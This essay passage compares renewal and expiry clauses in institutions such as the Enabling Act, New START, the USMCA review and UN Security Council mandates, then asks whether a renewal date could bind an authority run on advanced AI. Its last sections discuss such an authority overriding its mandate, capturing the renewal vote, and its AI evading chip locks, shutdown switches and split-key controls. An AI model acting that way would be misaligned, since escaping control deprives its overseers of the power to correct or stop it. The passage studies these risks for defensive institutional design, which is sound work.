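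Presidents who evade term limits usually have to change the rule, but Hitler could leave the Enabling Act's expiry clause in place for ten years because he controlled the people who applied it. The Reichstag had lost its independence within months of passing the act, more than three years before the first renewal. The regime presumably renewed the act to look lawful, and there is little reason to think it would have given up power if a vote had failed. The four-year term was short by the standards of treaties and charters, but still far too long. An AI authority with emergency powers could likewise take control of the body that renews its mandate, unless that body's members kept their own means of enforcing a refusal.

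### New START

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, took effect in February 2011 for ten years. The two governments could extend it once, for up to five years, and did so in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. After that, only a new agreement could replace the limits. President Biden had agreed to the extension without a Senate vote, but a new treaty would have needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate.

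Renewal was up to the two governments, and no institution could influence them. Inspections under the treaty had stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but the two countries made no formal agreement before the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

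*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement. Those six months passed without a negotiation. On 5 August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned down Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said that the two governments were holding no talks and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

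At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They did not set any limits on nuclear weapons.

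Public statements don't make clear how far either country has begun to expand its forces. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva claimed Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. The ambassador blamed the United States for the treaty's end, so his account is hardly neutral, but he also said Washington was not yet talking about an outright increase in warheads.

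The deadline put little pressure on the American government because Washington did not think the treaty was worth keeping on the old terms. China, whose arsenal was growing, had never been a member. Washington hoped that a lapse would lead to a better treaty that included China, but China had not agreed to negotiate. Members of an AI authority could make the same mistake if they let the authority expire in the hope of bringing in a power that had not joined.

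### The 2026 review of the North American trade agreement

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has an end date because the first Trump administration insisted on one. American officials initially proposed a limit of five years. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) reports that one official defended the limit by arguing that governments need political pressure before they will update an agreement. Canada and Mexico objected that businesses would not invest if they couldn't count on the agreement lasting. The three governments settled on 16 years, with a joint review in the sixth year at which they could extend the term.

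All three heads of government must confirm an extension in writing, so the members themselves decide on renewal and each has a veto. A refusal only leads to annual reviews until 2036. The agreement has no leadership of its own that might fight to survive, so the review shows only how members use a deadline to pressure one another.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told two committees of Congress that he was not prepared to recommend renewing the USMCA without changes, according to Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026). When the trade ministers met by video on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form". Greer's statement mentioned the agreement's shortcomings and the US trade deficits with both countries. An official said President Trump would instead seek separate deals with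 each country, lasting up to ten years, according to Fox Business' *US decides not to renew USMCA trade pact, will seek separate deals* (2026).

Many of the American demands related to China. In January US and Mexican officials had agreed to begin formal talks on more closely aligning their trade policies towards other countries and on stricter rules of origin, which determine how much of a product must come from North America to avoid tariffs (USTR, *Readout of Ambassador Greer’s Meeting with Mexican Secretary of Economy Marcelo Ebrard*, 2026). By the third round of talks, in July, the agenda covered labour, agriculture, electronic payments, steel, aluminium and cars (USTR, *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy*, 2026).

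Mexico had made one large concession before the review began. In December 2025 its Congress approved tariffs of up to 50 per cent on many goods from China and other countries that had no trade agreement with it. The government said it wanted to protect Mexican industry, but many observers thought it also wanted to please Washington.

Brookings finds that the review followed the required procedure but became entangled with tariffs, migration, fentanyl and organised crime, which governments could have discussed elsewhere. That left less attention for improving the agreement itself on subjects such as digital trade and AI. A scheduled review brings senior officials together and attracts attention, so the strongest member has every reason to attach other demands to it. The founders of an AI authority could restrict what a renewal may cover, but they could hardly stop governments from linking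 the issues in private.

Relations with Canada worsened after the review. In August the United States imposed 50 per cent tariffs on certain Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. After talks broke down, Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian cars from January 2027, according to Mexico Business News (2026). It also reported that 167 House Republicans backed delaying renewal until Canada and Mexico made concessions on tariffs and market access. By late November Greer thought the two sides were fairly close, but Percival (2026) reports in *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* that they still disagreed over cars, steel, aluminium and lumber.

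The effect of the renewal date is difficult to separate from that of the tariffs. A refusal to renew in July 2026 took nothing away from Canada or Mexico for ten years, whereas a tariff on cars would hurt them within weeks. Any member can also leave the agreement at six months' notice, and Trump had often threatened to do so. The review gave Washington an occasion to make demands and let it withhold its agreement to renew, but most of its leverage probably came from tariffs that it could have imposed in any year.

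The uncertainty hurts all three countries. If a factory opened today and needed fifteen years to pay for itself, the agreement would expire first. Marroquin Bitar, in *The United States Has Opted Not to Extend the USMCA*, expects the damage to be plants that companies never build, which are harder to notice than a sudden decline. Juan Carlos Baker, a former Mexican trade official writing alongside Marroquin Bitar, notes that American manufacturers depend on the same supply chains and may press the White House to settle. But the United States has by far the largest economy of the three and sells a smaller share of its output to the others than they sell to it, so waiting hurts it less. This fits the prediction that an expiry date helps whoever can best do without the agreement.

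Intelsat's smaller members used a promised renegotiation to take votes from the United States, whereas in the 2026 review of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement, the United States asked its weaker partners for more. An important difference is that the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink, while nobody expects Canada or Mexico to catch up with the American economy. If one country had a lasting lead in AI, the renewal of a global authority would probably look more like the trade review.

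By early December the three governments were working towards a smaller deal. EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reported that Greer saw the G20 summit in Florida as a chance for an interim agreement among all three. Mexico was further along than Canada. Barber (2026) explains in *The Tariff Deal Sheinbaum Wants* that Mexico wanted lower American tariffs on its cars, steel and aluminium and a guarantee against new ones. Its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said on 3 December that she was "quite optimistic". Baker Pineda (2026) warns in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?* that whatever Mexico concedes for tariff relief now could become the starting point for later talks on North American trade. An interim deal would leave the 2036 end date in place unless all three leaders also agreed in writing to extend the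 term.

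## Security Council renewals and the power of a single veto

The UN Security Council votes on mandate renewals many times a year, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. Its history shows how powerful states use renewal dates when a veto would end the mandate.

### One veto, two opposite effects

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. Decisions on anything other than procedure need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. An abstention doesn't count as a veto, so a permanent member can show disapproval without blocking a decision. Any seven members can also defeat a proposal by not voting for it.

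A Council mandate sets out what a peacekeeping force, a team of investigators or an aid operation may do and for how long, commonly six or twelve months. A mandate lapses unless the Council renews it, so one permanent member can end a body that the other fourteen members want to keep. Other Council decisions, including many sanctions, have no end date. Lifting them takes a new resolution, so a single veto can also keep a measure in force against the wishes of the rest of the Council.

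Even a small risk of a veto adds up over many renewals. If each permanent member independently had a 1 per cent chance of vetoing any given renewal, a body with a yearly mandate would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving twenty renewals. If the body instead had no end date, and each permanent member independently had a 50 per cent chance of favouring its closure, all five would agree to close it only about 3 per cent of the time.

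### Iraq and the move to time limits

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. In April 1991, after the war, it kept most of the ban and tied its end to Iraqi disarmament. It set no end date, and the conditions were vague. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, noted that the Council had also mentioned compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". Some members took this to include a resolution on how Iraq treated its own people. Each permanent member could therefore decide for itself whether Iraq had done enough, and an objection from any one of them kept the sanctions in place.

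The lawyer David Caron had already described this problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). He was concerned with what he called the "reverse veto", which stops the Council from ending something it has begun, whereas governments usually complain about vetoes that stop it from acting. He concluded that resolutions don't expire naturally, and proposed that the Council write a special voting rule into a resolution for ending it. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), explains that Caron meant a large majority of the Council with no veto, which would have given the elected members more power. The permanent members would have had to vote to reduce their own power, and they never made such a rule general practice.

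Galbraith notes that the United States used its reverse veto to prevent any easing of the sanctions on Iraq. From 1996 a programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but the sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

The Council eventually chose a simpler remedy than Caron's and put end dates on new sanctions. According to a United Nations record of the Council's practice, two sanctions resolutions in 2000 were the first with time limits. One imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. They made peace that December, and the embargo lapsed in May 2001. Oette (2002), in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, links the end of open-ended sanctions to the Iraqi experience.

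Supporters of time-limited sanctions must find nine votes again at each renewal. Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* warned that the United States and its allies might struggle to do so once Pakistan replaced Japan on the Council in 2025. That May, the Council renewed the sanctions on South Sudan with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions.

### Three mandates that Russia ended

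In August 2015 the Council unanimously set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The UN ran it jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on them. The team blamed some attacks on the Islamic State group and others on the Syrian government, Russia's ally. The Council renewed the team's mandate in November 2016.

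On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed the next renewal, saying it wanted to see the team's latest report first. Two days later the team found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the finding. On 16 November it vetoed another American draft, which had 11 votes in favour. A rival text that would have made the team redo its work got four. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension, which 12 members supported, and the team's mandate ended.

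Governments that wanted the investigations to continue turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020, almost two and a half years after the old one had closed.

Russia ended another Syrian mandate more gradually. From July 2014 the UN could bring aid into rebel-held areas through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed a draft that would have kept three of them open for a year, and the mandate then shrank.

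| Decision | Crossings | Term | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Four | Six months | 15 for |
| January 2020 | Two | Six months | 11 for, 4 abstaining |
| July 2020 | One | Twelve months | 12 for, 3 abstaining |
| July 2021 | One | Six months, plus six more after a report | 15 for |
| July 2022 | One | Six months | 12 for, 3 abstaining |
| January 2023 | One | Six months | 15 for |
| July 2023 | None | Nine months proposed | 13 for, 1 abstaining, Russia against |

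This is close to what bargaining models predict when a mandate lapses unless it is renewed. The governments paying for the aid needed the crossings more than Russia did, so they accepted a smaller mandate each time. Britain and the United States disliked the cuts of January 2020 enough to abstain, but a veto from either would have closed all the crossings.

After its veto in July 2023, Russia proposed its own six-month extension, which only China supported. Within days the Syrian government offered to let the UN use the last crossing, and deliveries through it resumed in September. The aid now required permission from the government the Council had originally meant to bypass.

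The third mandate belonged to a panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. The sanctions had no end date, but the panel needed renewal every year. Russia had voted for the sanctions, but after invading Ukraine it began buying North Korean weapons, which the sanctions forbid. The panel was investigating this trade. Russia could not lift the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed that. It asked instead for the sanctions to need yearly renewal too, but the Western members refused. Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April.

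In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team. Its first report, in May 2025, described military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The new team doesn't need Russia's consent, but it has no UN mandate, so Russia can more easily dismiss it as a group of rivals. The sanctions still legally bind every UN member because they continue unless the Council votes to end them. The mandate of the UN's own monitors expired unless the Council renewed it, so a single veto could end their work.

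### Closing the force in Lebanon

The United States ended UNIFIL, the peacekeeping force in Lebanon, without casting a veto, so a count of vetoes would miss this case. France, which drafts the Council's resolutions on Lebanon, circulated its first text on 15 August 2025 and a revised one on 21 August, according to Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025). The Council adopted the final version unanimously on 28 August, giving in to demands from the United States and Israel, as Naharnet reports.

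The resolution ends the mandate on 31 December 2026 and gives the force a year to withdraw. During that year, the force may protect UN staff and convoys, keep watch near its own positions and help to protect civilians (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council also asked the Secretary-General to present options for what should follow by June 2026. He submitted three, according to The National (2026).

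France's delegate had told the Council that the extra time would be crucial for Lebanon's government to take control of its territory, according to the United Nations. But in March 2026 another war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group. Israel now occupies large parts of southern Lebanon. Naharnet reported in late November that about 11,000 people still live in a handful of villages there and rely on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of the country.

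The war changed the conditions the Council had expected when it set the date, but the date stayed the same. Lebanon and France want an extension, which would need a new resolution that the United States could veto. American officials have said they could accept some kind of international force, perhaps a civilian one or a private contractor. Lebanon opposes a contractor. Hezbollah says it would accept UNIFIL or another force under a UN mandate.

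France has been drafting a resolution to avoid a gap. On 28 November, MTV Lebanon reported that the draft would delay the full withdrawal by six months and that France was shaping it to avoid a veto. On 3 December, *France Aims to Merge US-Israel-Lebanon Deal With UNSC Resolution 1701* (Ditz, 2026) described a draft that would combine the Council's 2006 ceasefire terms with a deal that the United States, Israel and Lebanon made in June. France has not released the text, and Ditz found no mention of a new peacekeeping force in reports about it. NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported the same day that the mandate was still due to end on 31 December and that the 7,500 peacekeepers were to begin leaving the next day.

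UNIFIL's monitoring of an American ally's forces may not be the whole reason for its closure. Israel and the United States made the serious complaint that Hezbollah had built up a large arsenal in the area the force patrolled. UNIFIL's commander answers that his mandate was to support the Lebanese army and never included disarming Hezbollah. The Council could have given the force a stronger mandate at any of its renewals, although troop-contributing countries might then have refused to send soldiers.

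### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but expected Russia or China might veto new ones. The negotiators got round this by changing what the Council would vote on.

Under resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this.

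Galbraith called the device a trigger termination and separated it into who may invoke it, what standard they must meet and how long it takes to have effect. The Council can vary each part, for example by requiring two permanent members, or a majority of the Council, to act together. She thought such a clause was lawful if it guarded against arbitrary use, and that this one did so "with little room to spare", since a single state's belief was enough to trigger it. She also expected governments to use such triggers rarely, because a state that acted alone could face serious political consequences.

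The United States was the first to try to use the trigger, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant, and most governments disregarded the attempt. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification. They had little time left, because the trigger and the rest of resolution 2231 were due to expire on 18 October.

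On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, while nine members voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote on 26 September. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time.

The resolution to keep sanctions lifted fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if nobody had a veto. The design mattered because it prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to block sanctions, as either could have done if nine members had instead voted to impose new ones.

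Russia, China and Iran called the move invalid, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the deal and had not properly completed the dispute procedure that was supposed to come first. The Europeans answered that they had tried that procedure and that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far above the agreed limit. The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, since it requires only a notification from a participant that believes another is in serious breach. The objection about the dispute procedure is harder to dismiss, because the deal required governments to use it before going to the Council. No court has ruled on the question.

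The European Union and Britain restored their sanctions. Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures, and on 18 October they and Iran declared that resolution 2231 had expired. Russia and China could not veto the trigger, but they could still refuse to enforce the sanctions it restored. If the founders of a global AI authority wanted a similar trigger, for instance to bring back limits that a leading country had escaped, they would have to name a court or panel in advance to decide whether a state had used it properly. Even then, the most powerful countries could ignore the ruling.

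### What renewals usually bring

No published study appears to have counted the Council's renewals by outcome. Galbraith found that the Council has almost always either set a time limit on a resolution or not specified how it ends, but she did not count what happened when the time limits expired. Judgements about the overall pattern therefore rest on individual cases, and the famous ones are mostly failures.

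Routine extension is almost certainly the most common result. The UN force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, has had a six-month mandate since 1974, and the Council has renewed it about a hundred times with few major changes. If each permanent member vetoed one renewal in a hundred at random, a body would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a hundred renewals. Permanent members evidently don't veto at random, and for decades none of them had much reason to end this force.

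Vetoes of renewals are rare even when the Council is badly divided. Security Council Report (2026) counted seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and only the one on the North Korea panel would have renewed a mandate.

Renewals sometimes bring substantial reform, usually because of a crisis. In March 2013 the Council extended its mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and added a brigade with orders to attack armed groups. Rebels had captured Goma four months earlier, and the existing mandate still had three months to run. UNIFIL's largest expansion came in 2006, after a war.

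The bodies that permanent members have forced to close were often monitoring those members or their allies. This was true in the Syrian and North Korean cases, and again in June 2009, when Russia vetoed an extension for UN observers in Georgia, where it had fought a war a year earlier. But in February 1999 China vetoed an extension for a UN force in Macedonia that was monitoring neither China nor a Chinese ally. Macedonia had recognised Taiwan a month earlier. China said that the force had done its job. Host governments can also end missions, as Mali did in 2023 when it told some 13,000 UN troops and police to leave.

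The number of mandates ended by a veto may also understate the veto's effect. Galbraith notes that people who carry out a time-limited mandate may pay close attention to each permanent member's concerns because they want the mandate renewed. This can be healthy if it makes them stick to their instructions. But an investigator might also soften a report about a permanent member's ally, and a count of votes would not show this.

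Expiry dates have occasionally worked against the strongest member. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia because it wanted to protect American peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. Two weeks later the Council gave a year's immunity to peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. It renewed the immunity in 2003 with 12 votes. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find nine votes for another year and withdrew its draft. The immunity lapsed because extending it required a new resolution, and a veto can only block resolutions.

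If the immunity had been open-ended, the United States could have vetoed any attempt to remove it. This is an argument for an AI authority with similar voting rules to put end dates on special powers and privileges, so that those who benefit must keep winning votes for them. Inspectors' mandates would be more secure if they were open-ended, because a single powerful member could not end them by refusing renewal. But that member could also veto the removal of incompetent or biased inspectors.

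## Whether a renewal date could bind an authority that controls advanced AI

Parliaments, presidents and peacekeeping forces rely on people who can stop working, paying or fighting for them when a mandate runs out. An authority that ran on advanced AI might need very few such people. Some writers have still proposed renewal dates for such an authority. Governments have also put review dates into the first rules and forums on AI, but these rules and forums are far weaker than that authority would be.

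### Proposed treaties with and without an end date

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill proposed that every major new law or institution have a reauthorization clause, requiring fresh approval after a set period such as 20 years. AGI could make commitments enforceable forever, so he thinks founders should make theirs explicitly temporary. He thinks the case is strongest for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AI systems, how to use resources in space and perhaps how to govern a project to build AGI.

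A term could also be measured in computation instead of years. Renewals would then come sooner if AI sped up events, but a fixed amount could run out too quickly. Suppose a term lasts until the world's AI computers have done as much work as they would do in 20 years at today's speed. If their total speed doubles every year, the first term ends after just under four years, the second lasts eleven months and the third seven. A count of computation would also miss improvements in software, which get more out of the same machines. If the authority owned most of the machines, members would need their own way to check the count.

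In January 2026 MacAskill published a draft treaty, also through Forethought, for a project he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Nine founding members, led by the United States, would build AGI together, and no member could train the most advanced models elsewhere without the project's permission. The treaty would be interim, and members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. AI would count as AGI once it could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and an expert committee would settle any doubt. The draft sets no default outcome if members miss the deadline, so the project might have to stop, or it might carry on under the old terms.

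The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Major decisions, including amendments, would need two thirds of the votes. The other members would have at most 48 per cent, so the United States could veto any permanent arrangement that would take away its majority.

MacAskill's outline also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this condition. Newcomers, including companies, can buy 23 per cent of the shares, but companies get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 68 per cent. Under the draft treaty, that would be enough to make major decisions alone.

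MacAskill argues that American control would give the United States a reason to join the project, since it could then entrench its lead in AI. This might win American support for the treaty. But the United States expected its lead in satellite communications to shrink when it joined Intelsat, whereas a country that joined to entrench its lead would probably not want to give it up a few years later.

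MacAskill (2025) also suggests starting with a very short term. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines the leading country calling a worldwide constitutional convention once somebody has built AI that matches human abilities and reliably does what people intend. Delegates would have one month and could adopt a temporary constitution that lasted only a year. In a related plan, he ties the date to a threshold of AI capability. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic data, would declare that very rapid progress was about to begin. The United States, having promised to do so in advance, would then pause its most advanced AI work for a month. Countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to negotiate treaties on matters such as new weapons and how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police. He wants the threshold to come early enough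 that other countries' threats still matter.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty with no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed, and restrict research that could make AI more capable.

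Under Article XIV, all members could attend a review conference every three years, an interval that may prove too long, according to the commentary. But the conference could not change the treaty. Amendments would take effect when the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, agreed on them, and the Council could ignore other members' suggestions. Under Article XV, a member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters of AI chips. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the others could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, bomb them. Threatening to leave would therefore give a dissatisfied member very little leverage.

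Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until the danger has passed, which might take decades, and a fixed expiry date could arrive long before then. They do include one small exception. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the head of the treaty's technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse without the Council's approval after 30 days.

The body in MacAskill's draft would control AGI, so it needs an end date more than MIRI's does, but it could also resist one more easily. A body that only prevented superintelligence, like MIRI's, would have inspectors and the backing of two great powers, but no superhuman AI to keep it in power.

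### Review dates that governments have adopted

Under the 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the lists and the system of supervision need amending. A year later, it must report on the whole Act. The Act stays in force whatever the reports recommend.

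Lawmakers made large changes without waiting for these reports. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, was published in the official journal nine days earlier. It postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A date set in ordinary legislation is binding only until the same legislature changes it.

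In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years, and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. Neither can give orders, and neither covers military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides that their continuation "may be considered and decided upon" at a review of the UN's digital policy, which IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20* dates to 2027. The word "may" allows the Assembly to do nothing, and the resolution doesn't specify whether the two bodies would then continue.

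The Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy, began in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The UN General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, according to the forum. On 17 December 2025 the Assembly made the forum permanent by consensus, in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*.

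Members had little to fear from a permanent forum. It makes no binding decisions and relies on voluntary contributions, so a government that dislikes it can stay away or stop paying. Members also used the last renewal to ask for changes, including wider participation by developing countries and a dialogue among governments. But the forum had terms of five, five and ten years before members made it permanent, which shows that members who are content with an institution may give up their renewal dates without any pressure. Members of an AI authority might do the same during a decade when they are satisfied with it.

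| Proposal or rule | Date or trigger | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's reauthorization clause | About 20 years, or an amount of computation | The institution ends |
| MacAskill's draft treaty | Five years after AGI, or 2045 | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A review every three years | The treaty continues |
| EU AI Act | Reports every year and every four years | The Act continues |
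| UN panel and Global Dialogue | A review in 2027 | Not specified |
| Internet Governance Forum | None since December 2025 | The forum continues |

### If the authority ignored the date

An authority with loyal AI forces could carry on after its mandate expired, as Hitler did when he renewed his Enabling Act powers by decree. It might not even need a decree. Rulers usually keep up an appearance of legality because judges, officers and civil servants care about it, but AI staff would care only if somebody had trained them to.

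If AGI can hold an institution to its founders' wishes for centuries, it can also hold the institution to their wish that it end. The founders could train the authority's AI systems to accept only orders given under the charter, and to refuse orders from leaders whose mandate had lapsed. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a related limit on the AI's instructions, which would stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

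This protection depends on training methods that reliably give AI systems the intended goals, and it lasts only as long as nobody retrains them. In MacAskill's draft, changing the limits on those instructions takes the same two-thirds vote as changing the treaty. Anyone who could win that vote before the expiry date could remove both the date and the AI systems' compliance with it.

Physical controls could help members enforce an expiry date. MacAskill suggests putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and giving the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut it down. He would also encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. Reassembling the weights would take two thirds of the founders, or six of nine. He proposes these measures for a different purpose,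 to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a reliable mathematical method for splitting a secret in this way in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The founders draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for example y = 7 + 3x, and give each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7. Lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one country alone learns almost nothing, and real systems use a form of arithmetic in which it learns nothing. To require six countries out of nine, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

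But encryption protects only a stored copy of the model. Computers have to decrypt the model to use it, and the authority would presumably already have it running on the expiry date. Taking back the keys would not stop a running system or erase a copy that somebody had made in the meantime.

Scher and colleagues mention a control that could stop AI systems that are already running. Manufacturers would build locks into all new AI chips so that the chips worked only while several governments kept approving their licences. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's computing centres, or put important equipment in third countries that could seize or destroy it. These options appear in the commentary to their draft treaty, not in the treaty itself. They think such methods are available or would need only "a little technological investment".

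A licensed chip stops if governments do nothing, as under a lapse default, whereas a switch resembles a continuation default because chips keep running unless somebody uses it. Suppose renewing the licences and using the switch each need the agreement of six of the nine founding governments. Four governments could stop the licensed chips by withholding approval, but four that supported the authority could prevent the others from using the switch. Licences therefore suit an expiry date much better.

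The number of governments that have to agree to a shutdown also affects safety. If each of nine founders could shut everything down alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown within ten years would be about 60 per cent. Hospitals and power grids might depend on those computers by then.

Members could try to enforce a renewal date by cutting off the authority's money. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so an army that lost Congress's support would soon be unable to pay its soldiers. This threat would be weaker against an authority that controls advanced AI, because AI systems draw no wages and a project that sold AGI's work to the whole world might earn more than all its members' contributions. Members would have more leverage through the supply of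 new chips. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of chip production and that new factories take a long time to build, but he expects this bargaining power to be strongest early on.

| Control | What already exists | What is still a sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Keys split among several holders | The mathematics, and ordinary use in computer security | Using it for the weights of an AGI |
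| Computing sites in several countries | Commercial data centres | Sites that members could close when a mandate expired |
| Shutdown switches held by several states | Ordinary power switches under one owner's control | Switches that work against the owner's wishes |
| Chip licences that several states must renew | Software licences that expire | Locks that a superhuman AI could not get around |
| Funds that stop | Army budgets, voluntary UN funds | Any version that would hurt an authority with its own income |

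Even controls that worked at first would weaken over time. An authority that ran its own chip factories could eventually replace the locked chips with unlocked ones, and its AI might find flaws that the designers had missed. Members would have to keep inspecting the factories for as long as they wanted the renewal date to bind the authority.

### If the authority controlled the vote

A renewing body can lose its independence without bribery or threats. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) describes a harmless example. In the year when governments were to decide the forum's future, the UN Secretary-General chose its 40 programme advisers from former advisers and members of the working group that preceded the forum. The members of the board that gathered outside opinion for the review also came from the forum's advisers and leaders. The forum documented its own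 achievements and held events alongside the decisive meeting. Governments still made the decision, and they had good reasons to approve of the forum. An authority that controls advanced AI could do all of this with far better research and far more persuasive advocates.

Members might even ask the authority's own AI whether to renew the authority's mandate. They would want independent advice, but in MacAskill's draft they could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Their own AI advisers might therefore be much less capable than the authority's AI. One solution would be to let members keep trusted copies of the authority's best model to inspect and question in private, though a copy might still share the original's biases.

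The authority could also change who counts as a voter. Forethought points out that populations could grow very fast after AGI, through digital citizens or artificial wombs and robot childcare. If votes were allocated by population, a country with 1 per cent of the world's people could win a majority in seven years by doubling its population every year while others stayed the same size. Forethought therefore recommends setting weighted voting shares at the start and keeping them fixed. It admits that fixed shares could become very unfair over time, and a renewal would be the natural time to correct them.

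The number of governments the authority has to win over depends on whether its mandate lapses or continues by default. Suppose that each of nine governments has a one in five chance of falling under its influence, independently of the others. If the authority needs six votes to continue, it has about a 0.3 per cent chance of controlling enough of them. If members need six votes to end it, the authority needs only four supporters, and its chance rises to about 9 per cent. Real governments would not be independent, particularly if they all took advice from the same AI, so both figures are too low. The gap between them is still a good argument for making the mandate lapse by default.

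### If the date came too late

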